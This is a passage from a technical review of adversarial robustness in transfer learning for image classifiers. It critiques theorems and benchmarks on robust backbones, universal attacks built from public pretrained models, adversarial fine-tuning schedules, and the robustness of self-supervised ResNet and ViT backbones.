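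The condition in Theorem 2 is also conservative. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 backbone, 42.2% of images survived the attack, but only 13.4% met the condition. In every row where any images met it, all of them survived. This does not guarantee robustness, because PGD may miss a larger feature shift than the one it finds. A guarantee would require a proven upper bound on the shift, and an attack gives only a lower bound. Attacking the backbone before transfer therefore cannot by itself provide the downstream robustness guarantees that Nern and colleagues suggest it could.

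The score is more useful as a warning that a classifier may lose accuracy under attack. The ImageNet backbone scored 1.27 on ImageNet. Its score was about 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST, and on both tasks the classifier lost most or all of its accuracy under attack. On Intel Image, whose photographs look more like ImageNet's, the score was about twice as high as on ImageNet, and the classifier lost only six points of accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-100 backbone scored 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and at most 2.11 on the new tasks, and on each new task more than half of the classifier's correct answers stayed correct under attack.

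The score is much cruder as a measurement. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, Fashion-MNIST has twice the score of CIFAR-10 and yet a higher robust accuracy. Image size also had a large effect on robust accuracy but a much smaller one on the score. Nern and colleagues had enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels to suit the ImageNet backbone. Enlarging them to only 128 pixels raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 86%, while the score dropped only from 15.7 to 12.7.

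The two halves of the table also used different attack budgets. The ImageNet backbone faced an attack of only 1/255, because enlarging small images creates blocks of identical pixels. The weaker attack makes its collapse on CIFAR-10 more striking, but it also means that its 85.3% on Intel Image is not evidence that it is more robust than the other backbone.

### Robust and standard backbones compared

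Both backbones in the table are robust, but a smaller experiment in the same paper measures what a user loses by choosing a standard one. Nern and colleagues trained a five-layer network to predict the orientation of simple computer-drawn shapes, once normally and once adversarially, then trained linear layers on its features to predict the shapes' size, orientation and position. Under an attack of 16/255, the sensitivity score was 2.3 for the adversarially trained network and 23.8 for the standard one. An untrained network with random weights scored 29.3, so by this measure ordinary training did little to make the features less sensitive. The normalised loss gap was 13 to about 150 times as large for the standard network as for the robust one, depending on which property the linear layer predicted.

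That fits the theory well, though it comes from a tiny network and artificial images. The theorems prove only that a small feature shift implies a small loss of robustness. A large shift could in principle be harmless if it lay in directions that don't affect the final layer's output.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) comes closer to proving the other direction, but only for simplified transformers that learn to classify points drawn from overlapping clouds. These models adapt to a new task by reading labelled examples in their input, with their weights fixed. After adversarial pretraining, a deep enough model approaches the best possible robustness on each new task using only clean examples. A model with standard pretraining can't reach that optimum, even with unlimited pretraining tasks and examples. It may still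 have some robustness, and nobody knows how far the result extends to real networks.

### A bound from the contrastive loss

The sensitivity score is useful for checking a finished backbone. A developer who wants to produce robust features needs a loss to train on, and the adversarial contrastive loss is an obvious candidate because it also compares clean and attacked features without labels. Liu and colleagues set out to prove that a low value of this loss protects a downstream classifier. Their theorem concerns the auto-encoder that they place in front of a frozen foundation model. With e for its encoder, M for the number of unrelated images in the loss, τ for the temperature and ℓ for the average contrastive loss, the bound is

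$$\text{adversarial loss} - \text{clean loss}\ \le\ \Lambda\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(M+1)-\ell\big)}$$

Λ is a Lipschitz constant: the most that the classification loss can change per unit of distance between two sets of encoder features.

The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Because the encoder gives one fixed output for each image, this is the distance between the feature vectors $e(x)$ and $e(x^{\mathrm{adv}})$. By the definition of Λ, the classification loss changes by at most Λ times that distance. If both vectors have length 1 and c is the cosine of the angle between them, the distance is $\sqrt{2-2c}$. The square root is concave, so the average distance is at most $\sqrt{2-2\bar c}$, where $\bar c$ is the average cosine.

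The proof then has to show that a low contrastive loss makes $\bar c$ high. If $s_1,\dots,s_M$ are the similarities between an image and the unrelated images, its contrastive loss is

$$-\frac{c}{\tau}+\ln\Big(e^{c/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{s_j/\tau}\Big)$$

Averaging and rearranging gives $\bar c$ as τ times the difference between the average logarithm and ℓ. Liu and colleagues replace the average logarithm with $\ln(M+1)$, its value if every similarity were zero, and claim that the true average is at least as large. Substituting the result into $\sqrt{2-2\bar c}$ gives the theorem.

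### Problems with the proof

The claim about the logarithm holds if the average of all M + 1 similarities is zero or more, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if one unrelated image has similarity −1, an attacked image has similarity 0, and the temperature is 0.5, the logarithm is about 0.13, which is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Contrastive training lowers the similarities between unrelated images, so negative values are likely.

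The error is small when training has worked. A batch of 32 images and their attacked versions gives 64 feature vectors. If the attacked features coincide with the clean ones, the average similarity between different vectors is at least −1/63, because the sum of all 64 vectors can't have a negative squared length. Allowing for this adds only about 0.03 under the square root.

The paper also defines the loss in two different ways. In the main text, the denominator contains only the unrelated images, whereas in the proof it also includes the attacked version of the image itself. The batch of 32 gives each image 62 unrelated vectors. Suppose that the encoder is perfectly robust, so the attack does not move its features at all, and that all unrelated features are at right angles. At a temperature of 0.5, the main text's loss makes the quantity under the square root about −0.016, which has no real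 square root. The theorem therefore needs the proof's version of the loss.

With the proof's version, the same perfect encoder gives a square root of about 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.08 at 0.1, although the true feature shift is zero in both cases. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so at the lower temperature the bound allows a shift of more than half the maximum.

The constant Λ is a more serious problem. In the theorem of Nern and colleagues, only the final linear layer comes after the features, and the user can read its weights. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the features still have to pass through the decoder, the entire foundation model and the final layer, so Λ has to cover all three. Their formula for Λ includes the decoder's Lipschitz constant and a limit on the classification loss but omits the foundation model's Lipschitz constant. That constant may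 be enormous, because the foundation model is standard and small changes to its input can cause large changes in its output, which is why it needed a pre-processor.

Even a smooth and accurate classifier can't have a very small Λ. Suppose it gives the label "cat" a probability of 99% for a picture of a cat and 0.1% for a picture of a truck. The loss for that label is then 0.01 on the cat and 6.9 on the truck. If the two pictures' features are at right angles, they are 1.41 apart, so Λ is at least 4.9. The perfect encoder's bound is then at least 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and at least 5.3 at 0.1, compared with a loss of 2.3 for guessing among ten classes.

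The theorem also doesn't quite describe the system Liu and colleagues built. They compute the contrastive loss on a 128-number projection of the encoder's output, but the decoder receives the unprojected output. An attack could leave the projection almost unchanged and still alter what the decoder receives. The cosine also ignores changes in vector length, a problem the proof avoids by assuming that all vectors have length 1.

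The theorem gives a sensible reason to try the method, but its bound is too loose to predict how much robustness a given system will have, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works.

### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

Training an auto-encoder to turn attacked images back into clean ones doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, even if the remaining error is small. Liu and colleagues show this with a counterexample in their Proposition 1. They take a finite number of images that are far enough apart that the regions an attack can reach don't overlap. Their auto-encoder copies its input exactly, so it reconstructs clean images perfectly, and its output for an attacked image differs from the original only by the tiny perturbation. Yet their classifier gives the correct label a probability close to 1 on each clean image and close to 0 on every altered image within the attack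 budget.

In an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 causes a mean squared error of less than 0.001. An auto-encoder that reproduces the whole attack therefore scores very well on this measure, while one that removes part of the attack but slightly blurs the image may score worse.

The example is weaker evidence against reconstruction than it appears, because the same construction also works against the contrastive loss. If the images point in different directions and the budget is small compared with their length, copying the input leaves the clean and attacked features almost aligned. The contrastive loss is then low, but the classifier still fails. Theorem 1 excludes this case by assuming a finite Λ, which Proposition 1 does not assume. If we add a comparable limit on how quickly the classifier's loss can change with its input, a low error in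 reconstructing attacked images also bounds the adversarial loss. The two results therefore don't establish that contrastive training is better than reconstruction, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Attacks computed on a public backbone

Because downstream classifiers depend on pretrained features, anyone can try to attack them by downloading a public backbone and looking for image changes that disrupt its features. The attacker does not need to know who will fine-tune the backbone or for what. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single pattern made this way can fool many fine-tuned models when added to every image.

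Ban and Dong measured how much each layer's weights change in fine-tuning and found that the earliest layers change least. These layers pick out edges and textures, which most image tasks need. They therefore search for a pattern that makes the outputs of the first layer or two as large as possible, which drowns out the useful signal in all later layers. They also optimise the pattern on random noise of varying brightness and contrast, so that it doesn't depend too closely on ImageNet's images.

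Models fine-tuned from a vision transformer pretrained with MAE misclassified an average of 95.3% of test images across ten tasks under an attack with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. The averages were 77.8% for models fine-tuned from ResNet50 and 72.2% for those from ResNet101, both convolutional networks. The attacker used neither the fine-tuned models' weights nor their data.

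The averages include errors that the models would have made without an attack. Ban and Dong also tested each pattern at four stages of its optimisation and reported the best result, a choice that an attacker with no access to the downstream task couldn't make. The results varied a lot between tasks. Under attack, the models fine-tuned from ResNet101 got only 14.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 11.4% of the house numbers in the SVHN dataset wrong, so the pattern did little harm there. With the same pattern, the model for photographs of cars got 94.2% wrong.

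A comparison with an older attack supports the idea that the weakness is in the shared features. The older attack searches for a single pattern that pushes images across an ImageNet classifier's decision boundaries. On ResNet101, it caused an error rate of 88.1% on ImageNet but only 43.9% on the fine-tuned tasks. The basic first-layer attack caused an error rate of only 37.4% on ImageNet but 67% on the fine-tuned tasks. Fine-tuning replaces the decision boundaries, so an attack on them becomes much less effective, while an attack on early features remains mostly effective.

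Later attacks need less knowledge or do more specific damage. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) compared several of them. Ban and Dong's attack was the strongest overall when the attacker had full knowledge of the pretraining, and AdvEncoder, from *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), was the strongest when that knowledge was partial. The choice of images used to create the attack made little difference. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), an attack succeeds only if it produces a particular wrong answer.

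An attacker benefits from knowing which backbone the victim used. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on three frozen backbones. Attacks computed on DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, succeeded 31% of the time against detectors based on CLIP and 28% of the time against those based on Swin. Attacks between Swin and CLIP succeeded about 56% of the time. Keeping the backbone secret therefore gives some protection, but a few well-known models are so widely used that an attacker could try them all.

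Users can defend against these attacks with adversarial fine-tuning, but this can lower accuracy on clean inputs. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites a case in which the defence from the 2024 comparison raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. These attacks are also weaker than those that use the finished model's gradients, so a model that resists them may still fail an ordinary white-box test, in which the attacker has full access to the model.

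### Full fine-tuning changes the features

The theorems of Nern and colleagues still apply after full fine-tuning, but to the fine-tuned features. A robustness score computed on the pretrained backbone no longer predicts the downstream classifier's robustness, because fine-tuning has changed the backbone.

Full fine-tuning can drastically reduce robustness. In one experiment, fully fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-100 backbone on clean CIFAR-10 images raised its sensitivity score from 0.98 to 8.93. Compared with a linear probe, clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 42.2% to 3.9%, a loss that a user who checked only clean accuracy would have missed.

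With the ImageNet backbone, full fine-tuning helped. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 15.7 to 12.6 and robust accuracy rose from about 16% to 38.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy rose from zero to 63.5%. The original features suited the small, enlarged images so poorly that almost any adaptation was an improvement. The attack budget was again only 1/255, so these gains might not hold under the attack used on the other backbone. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before transfer may indicate that full fine-tuning will preserve more robustness than linear probing, which is plausible but rests on very few cases.

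Full fine-tuning does not reliably make a standard backbone robust either. Ban and Dong fine-tuned one model on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. After five epochs, its accuracy was 95.38% on clean images and 55.02% under their attack. By epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen to 97.01% but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%, even though the attack pattern came from the original backbone and the model had had more time to diverge from that backbone.

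## Can adversarial training at the fine-tuning stage make up for a non-robust pretrained model?

A user with a standard backbone and a small labelled dataset can run adversarial training on the task's images, updating the last layer, a few added weights or the whole network. The resulting robustness depends mostly on which weights the user trains and how strong the attack is early in training.

### Six ways to fine-tune the same backbone

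In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of fine-tuning two image transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B: full fine-tuning, linear probing, adapters, LoRA, visual prompts, and training only the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. They trained on seven-step PGD attacks and tested on ten-step ones, both with a budget of 8/255. The tasks were CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects that has only 57 per class.

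They started from a standard backbone pretrained on ImageNet and a robust one adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255. For ViT, they also tried the image encoder of a CLIP model pretrained on about two billion captioned images. The table gives the ViT models' robust accuracy in per cent.

| Weights trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech256, standard | Caltech256, CLIP | Caltech256, robust |
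|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.5 | 45.3 | 51.6 | 25.9 | 5.3 | 36.7 |
| Adapters | 29.1 | 28.5 | 52.6 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 46.5 |
| LoRA | 47.7 | 41.0 | 56.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 45.2 |
| Biases | 31.2 | 32.1 | 52.9 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 47.2 |
| Visual prompts | 31.4 | 24.9 | 54.3 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Last layer only | 0.2 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 48.2 |

With a standard backbone, adversarial linear probing never reached 2% robust accuracy on either ViT or Swin. The parameter-efficient methods all stayed below 20% on Caltech256. Full fine-tuning did best. It nearly matched the robust backbone on CIFAR-10 but remained 11 points behind on Caltech256, which has far fewer images per class.

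LoRA's results differed sharply between datasets. Starting from the standard ViT, it reached 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, within three points of full fine-tuning, but only 1.1% on Caltech256. Its clean accuracy on Caltech256 was also about 1%, which is close to guessing among 257 classes. LoRA added the same kind of small corrections to the backbone in both cases, so the training itself probably failed on Caltech256, and a different training procedure might have worked.

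CLIP's much larger pretraining set did not help. Full fine-tuning from CLIP gave 5.3% on Caltech256, compared with 25.9% from the standard ImageNet backbone. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for natural changes to images, such as sketches and unusual viewpoints. Models pretrained on two billion captioned images handled these changes very well, but after fine-tuning on a small dataset they did worse than models pretrained on less data. The study didn't test adversarial attacks, so it shows only that a large pretraining set doesn't protect a model from losing robustness to natural changes during fine-tuning.

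### How much robustness comes from the backbone?

With a robust backbone, the methods rank differently. On Caltech256, adversarial linear probing beat every other method, with robust accuracy of 48.2% for ViT and 54.5% for Swin. Most of that robustness came from the backbone. When Hua and colleagues trained Swin's last layer on clean images only, the model still had 47.1% robust accuracy, whereas full fine-tuning on clean images left 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, which looks much less like ImageNet than Caltech256 does, adversarial linear probing gave Swin only 37.3%, compared with 59.1% for adversarial full fine-tuning.

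A user can estimate in advance whether linear probing will be enough. If ordinary linear probing matches the clean accuracy of ordinary full fine-tuning, adversarial linear probing tends to match the robustness of adversarial full fine-tuning. Across 51 models on five datasets, Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the two comparisons. Each model appears in several of the pairs used to compute that correlation, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

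Hua and colleagues turned the finding into a method called robust linear initialisation, or RoLI. Normally the new last layer starts with random weights, so the first updates to the backbone are based on a meaningless signal and can damage good features. RoLI first trains only the last layer, adversarially, on the frozen robust backbone. Starting from that layer, it then adversarially fine-tunes either the whole network or a small set of weights. Averaged over four fine-tuning methods and five datasets with Swin, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points compared with a random start.

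By our count, all of the net improvement in robustness comes from two datasets, Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs (120 dog breeds). On CUB-200 (bird photographs), RoLI lowered robust accuracy for three of the four methods. Its largest gain was with full fine-tuning on Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. But linear probing alone had already reached 45.5% with the same clean accuracy, so the full fine-tuning that followed added almost nothing. Dogs is also an unusually easy case, because its photographs come from ImageNet, which was used to adversarially pretrain the backbone.

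The ten-step attack, PGD-10, also overstates the robustness of linear probing. On Dogs at 8/255, the probe's robust accuracy fell from 45.5% under PGD-10 to 30.9% under AutoAttack. Adapters fell only from 42.2% to 36.3% and overtook it. Hua and colleagues attribute the probe's weakness at 8/255 to the backbone's smaller pretraining budget of 4/255. This probably explains part of it, since at 4/255 the probe beat every other randomly initialised method under AutoAttack, with 73.5%. But the probe also led at 8/255 under PGD-10, so the strength of the attack clearly matters too. RoLI still has an average gain of 3.5 points under AutoAttack.

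Two earlier methods, TWINS and AutoLoRA, also try to preserve the robustness of a robust backbone. TWINS runs two networks with shared weights to keep the statistics of the pretraining data separate from those of the new task. AutoLoRA trains a LoRA branch on clean images and the backbone on adversarial ones. RoLI with full fine-tuning has higher average scores than either, but it used Swin, while they used the older ResNet-50. Ordinary adversarial full fine-tuning of Swin already beat both on average, so the comparison is weak evidence that RoLI itself is better.

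### Why training stalls under a full-strength attack

In all of these experiments, the attack had its full budget from the first epoch. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that this causes much of the trouble. They fully fine-tuned six standard backbones for 50 epochs on Caltech256, Stanford Dogs, CUB-200, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants).

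In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed budget of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. The later the model began to learn the task, the lower its final accuracy, with an absolute correlation above 0.9. Ngnawé and colleagues use the term "suboptimal transfer" for this outcome, in which clean accuracy ends up well below what ordinary fine-tuning of the same backbone would give. In their tests with ViT and Swin, even a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%.

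Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and strengthens the attack gradually. If $\epsilon_g$ is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \epsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \epsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. With a target of 8/255, the model trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs, and the attack strength then rises to about 2.6/255 at epoch 20 and the full 8/255 from epoch 37. They chose both values from the training curves of a failed run. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model had nearly finished learning the task by epoch 11, while under the fixed attack it began learning around epoch 37 on average.

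The schedule probably works because the clean loss and the adversarial loss pull the weights in different directions at the start. For Swin on Cars, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss. Under the fixed attack, the adversarial loss barely changed for about 20 epochs. The scheduled run first reached a low clean loss, then lowered the adversarial loss with little increase in the clean loss.

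The gradual increase in attack strength is essential. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from no attack to the full 4/255 at epoch 12, Swin's clean accuracy on Cars fell to 1.9% and never recovered. A steady increase from the first epoch to the last worked fairly well, with 82.3% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy, compared with 84.7% and 43.2% for the standard schedule. An increase between epochs 5 and 25 gave 81.1% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy. The published settings are therefore not the best for robustness on this task, but this comparison used the test set, and a user would have to find better settings on validation images.

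They also tested an automatic version, which begins to strengthen the attack when validation accuracy levels off. It also avoided the failures, but robust accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower than with the fixed schedule.

One run took between 15 minutes and an hour on four H100 GPUs, which many users could afford. The schedule can also save some computation because the first 12 epochs don't use attacks.

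### Expected robustness and what it can hide

To compare the two ways of training, Ngnawé and colleagues introduced a measure called expected robustness. It is the average accuracy over all attack budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\epsilon}\,d\epsilon$$

In practice, they measure accuracy at every multiple of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. The table gives some of their results at 4/255 as percentages, in the order clean accuracy, robust accuracy at the full budget, and expected robustness.

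| Backbone and task | Fixed attack | Epsilon-Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT, Cars | 4.9 / 3.0 / 3.7 | 86.7 / 58.6 / 75.0 |
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 / 6.1 | 73.8 / 32.0 / 53.8 |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 80.0 / 57.2 / 69.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 / 72.0 |
| ConvNeXt, Dogs | 68.9 / 31.6 / 50.6 | 78.4 / 26.3 / 53.2 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 67.5 / 40.0 / 53.7 | 76.6 / 34.7 / 55.7 |

For CLIP-ViT on Cars, the fixed attack produced a useless model, while the schedule produced a good one. Where the fixed attack worked, as with Swin on Caltech256, the schedule mostly improved clean accuracy. At 4/255, the fixed attack gave higher robust accuracy at the full budget than the schedule in nine of the 30 combinations of backbone and task. At 8/255, where the fixed attack usually failed, it gave higher robust accuracy in only three, one of them by 0.03 points.

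Expected robustness rose in all 60 comparisons, including those in which robust accuracy fell. With ConvNeXt on Dogs, it rose by 2.6 points while accuracy at the full attack budget dropped by 5.3. This can happen because expected robustness averages accuracy over attack strengths. A model whose accuracy declines steadily from 90% to 30% scores 60%, the same as one that declines from 70% to 50%. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the average is realistic because a deployed model may receive both altered and unaltered images. That is reasonable for a mixed stream of inputs, but an attacker who can use the full budget has no reason to pick a smaller one at random. For a user worried about such an attacker, accuracy at the full budget is the more relevant measure.

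Ngnawé and colleagues measured most of these figures with a ten-step APGD attack. They ran AutoAttack only for Swin on Cars and Aircraft, where it lowered the scheduled models' robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The improvement on those tasks therefore looks real rather than a result of gradient masking.

### A wider choice of backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested how the choice of backbone interacts with the compute available. It combined its 40 backbones with two losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES), three fine-tuning protocols and six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The protocols were 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, five epochs of full fine-tuning and 50 epochs of linear probing. All the training attacks had a budget of 4/255. Each model was tested on clean images, everyday corruptions such as blur and snow, and attacks under three different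 norms. Summing the accuracies on these five kinds of input over the six datasets gives a score out of 30.

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-Base fine-tuned with TRADES ranked first with a score of 19.79. This convolutional network had standard supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The best robust backbone ranked ninth. Robust backbones took the top three places with five epochs and with linear probing, but the highest scores were only 7.73 and 9.13, respectively.

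These rankings reflect other differences besides robust pretraining, especially the size of the pretraining dataset. The robust backbones were all pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. For each one, the benchmark includes a standard backbone of the same type and size pretrained on the same dataset, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the scores out of 30 for fine-tuning with TRADES.

| Backbone | Standard, 50 epochs | Robust, 50 epochs | Standard, 5 epochs | Robust, 5 epochs |
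|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 16.4 | 16.6 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 15.6 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| ViT-Base | 12.5 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 6.9 | 13.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

With 50 epochs, robust pretraining nearly doubled DeiT-Small's score, barely changed ConvNeXt-Base's, and lowered ViT-Base's. Using the larger ImageNet-22k dataset added more than three points to ConvNeXt-Base's score, far more than robust pretraining did.

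With five epochs, the robust version scored higher in only two of the five pairs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* nevertheless calls robust pretraining the clear winner when resources are limited, because the robust version won all five pairs by Borda count. This method ranks all the configurations separately for each dataset and kind of input, then adds up their positions. When most models barely work, small differences in accuracy can move a model many places in these rankings, whereas a model can get a high sum of accuracies by doing well on a few tasks. The case for robust backbones in short fine-tuning runs is therefore weaker than the ranking suggests. The hyperparameter search adds more noise, because every configuration got the same 140 minutes, so the larger models got fewer trials.

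The total score can also be high without much adversarial robustness. A standard Swin scored 8.0 with linear probing, not far below the best robust backbone. Clean images and everyday corruptions account for 12 of the 30 points, so Swin could have earned its whole score without resisting any attack. The attacks were also easier than a full AutoAttack evaluation, because they were rotated so that each test image received only one of the four.

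### Is robust pretraining necessary?

The TWINS paper called robust pretraining "indispensable" for downstream robustness, and Hua and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Ngnawé and colleagues and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* obtained useful robustness without robust pretraining. Differences in which weights each study trained, and how, explain most of the disagreement.

A robust backbone is necessary if the user trains only the last layer, because the features stay as vulnerable as they were, and no schedule is likely to change that. It isn't necessary if the user trains the whole model, but the schedule then matters a lot, as results for CLIP on Caltech256 show. At 8/255, Hua and colleagues got 5.3% robust accuracy by fully fine-tuning a CLIP ViT with a fixed attack. On the same data split, Ngnawé and colleagues got 7.3% with a fixed attack and 33.7% with their schedule. The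 33.7% is close to the 36.7% that Hua and colleagues got by fully fine-tuning a robust ViT, although the two studies used slightly different attacks.

A robust backbone usually gives more robustness at the target budget. On Aircraft at 4/255, the standard Swin with the schedule and the robust Swin with a fixed attack both had a clean accuracy of about 74%, but robust accuracy was 32.0% for the standard model and 56.5% for the robust one. For ConvNeXt on Cars, robust accuracy was 57.7% with the standard backbone and 68.4% with the robust one. However, a standard ConvNeXt from CLIP reached 74.1% on Cars with the schedule, and it also beat the robust ConvNeXt on clean images. Its two billion pretraining images may have included many cars, and it trailed the robust backbone by 11 points on Aircraft and 14 on Caltech256.

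Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is the least settled case. The poor results of Hua and colleagues all come from fixed attacks, and Ngnawé and colleagues left combining their schedule with LoRA for later work. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) tries a similar idea, changing the attack during LoRA training when adapting CLIP to a new task from a few examples. Rerunning the failed Caltech256 experiments with a gradually strengthening attack would show whether LoRA or the fixed budget caused the failure.

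Adversarially training a small share of a model's weights can produce as much robustness as training all of them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) introduces SAFT, which adversarially trains a small, scattered set of weights. On ViT-B, SAFT trained 3.6% of the weights and had higher robust accuracy than adversarial full fine-tuning under all four attacks tested, although its clean accuracy was 2.5% lower. It also beat LoRA on ViT-B by 2.8% under PGD-20. The paper suggests that full fine-tuning suffers more from robust overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. SAFT's advantage over full fine-tuning may be small in general: with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 49.0% for full fine-tuning. Each comparison also uses the same backbone throughout,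 so the results don't measure how much a more robust backbone would add.

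## How much robustness does contrastive pretraining pass on?

A user who cannot adversarially fine-tune a whole network depends on whatever robustness the backbone already has. Developers pretrain many image backbones without labels, often with contrastive methods that teach the network to give a photograph the same features after cropping or recolouring. Those features mostly don't stay the same under attack unless the developer also attacks the images during pretraining.

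### Standard self-supervised backbones

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised backbones with one trained on ImageNet's labels. All eight are ResNet-50 networks with standard training. The seven self-supervised methods all train the network to treat two views of an image alike. SimCLR and MoCoV3 are contrastive in the strict sense because they also push the features of unrelated images apart. Barlow Twins, BYOL, DINO, SwAV and VICReg use other methods to stop the network from giving every image the same features.

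Of the 34 attacks on each model, 18 compute a separate change for every image and 16 look for a single pattern to add to all images, as Ban and Dong did. Most of the PGD attacks have a budget of 0.25 or 1. The unit must be 1/255, because a budget of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. Even the larger budget is therefore only a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

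| Backbone | Clean | Average over 34 attacks | PGD-40, 0.25/255 | PGD-40, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 0.8 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 0.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 1.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 1.2 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 35.4 | 0.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 25.9 | 0.1 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 26.8 | 0.2 |

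Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models are generally more robust than the supervised one. Four of the seven self-supervised models had higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised model. The comparison relies mainly on the share of clean accuracy that each model loses, which makes a model with low clean accuracy look more robust. SimCLR lost 53% of its clean accuracy and the supervised model lost 55%, yet SimCLR classified fewer attacked images correctly.

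The last column matters more for defence. With 40 attack steps and a budget of 1/255, the best self-supervised backbone kept 1.2% accuracy and the supervised one 0.3%, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. This attack is much weaker than the standard test.

The average hides this collapse because it mixes attacks of very different strength. Every model kept at least 66% accuracy under an attack that changes a single pixel but fell to 0% under EADEN. EADEN is designed to keep the change small but doesn't cap it at a fixed budget, so its result is little evidence of how robust a model is at a given ε.

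MoCoV3's lead over the supervised model comes mostly from single-pattern attacks, against which it averaged 47.8% accuracy, compared with 38.0% for the supervised model. Against attacks computed for each image, the averages were 34.0% and 31.4%. Results also varied widely among the self-supervised models. Under Ban and Dong's basic first-layer attack, accuracy was 7.8% for SimCLR, 26.7% for the supervised model, and 51.1% for DINO. A user can therefore infer rather little about a backbone's robustness from the fact that it was pretrained without labels.

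It isn't clear why MoCoV3 did best. Çağatan and colleagues partly credit its momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the network that supplies features for comparison. But the first version of MoCo also had one and lost 71% of its accuracy under attack, compared with 52% for the second version and 46% for the third. The small extra networks that the later versions attach to the encoder during training seem a better explanation, although the versions also differ in batch size and image transformations. Longer training doesn't seem to help against strong attacks. Between 100 and 1,000 epochs, MoCoV3's clean accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.6%, while its accuracy under the 40-step attack at 1/255 fell from 1.8% to 0.8%.

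The highest figure under that attack was 8.4%, from DINO with a vision transformer (ViT-B). DINO kept only 0.1% with a ResNet-50, and MoCoV3 kept only about 1% with either architecture. Çağatan and colleagues report no supervised transformer in this comparison, so DINO's result may be due as much to the architecture as to training without labels.

### What happens on new tasks

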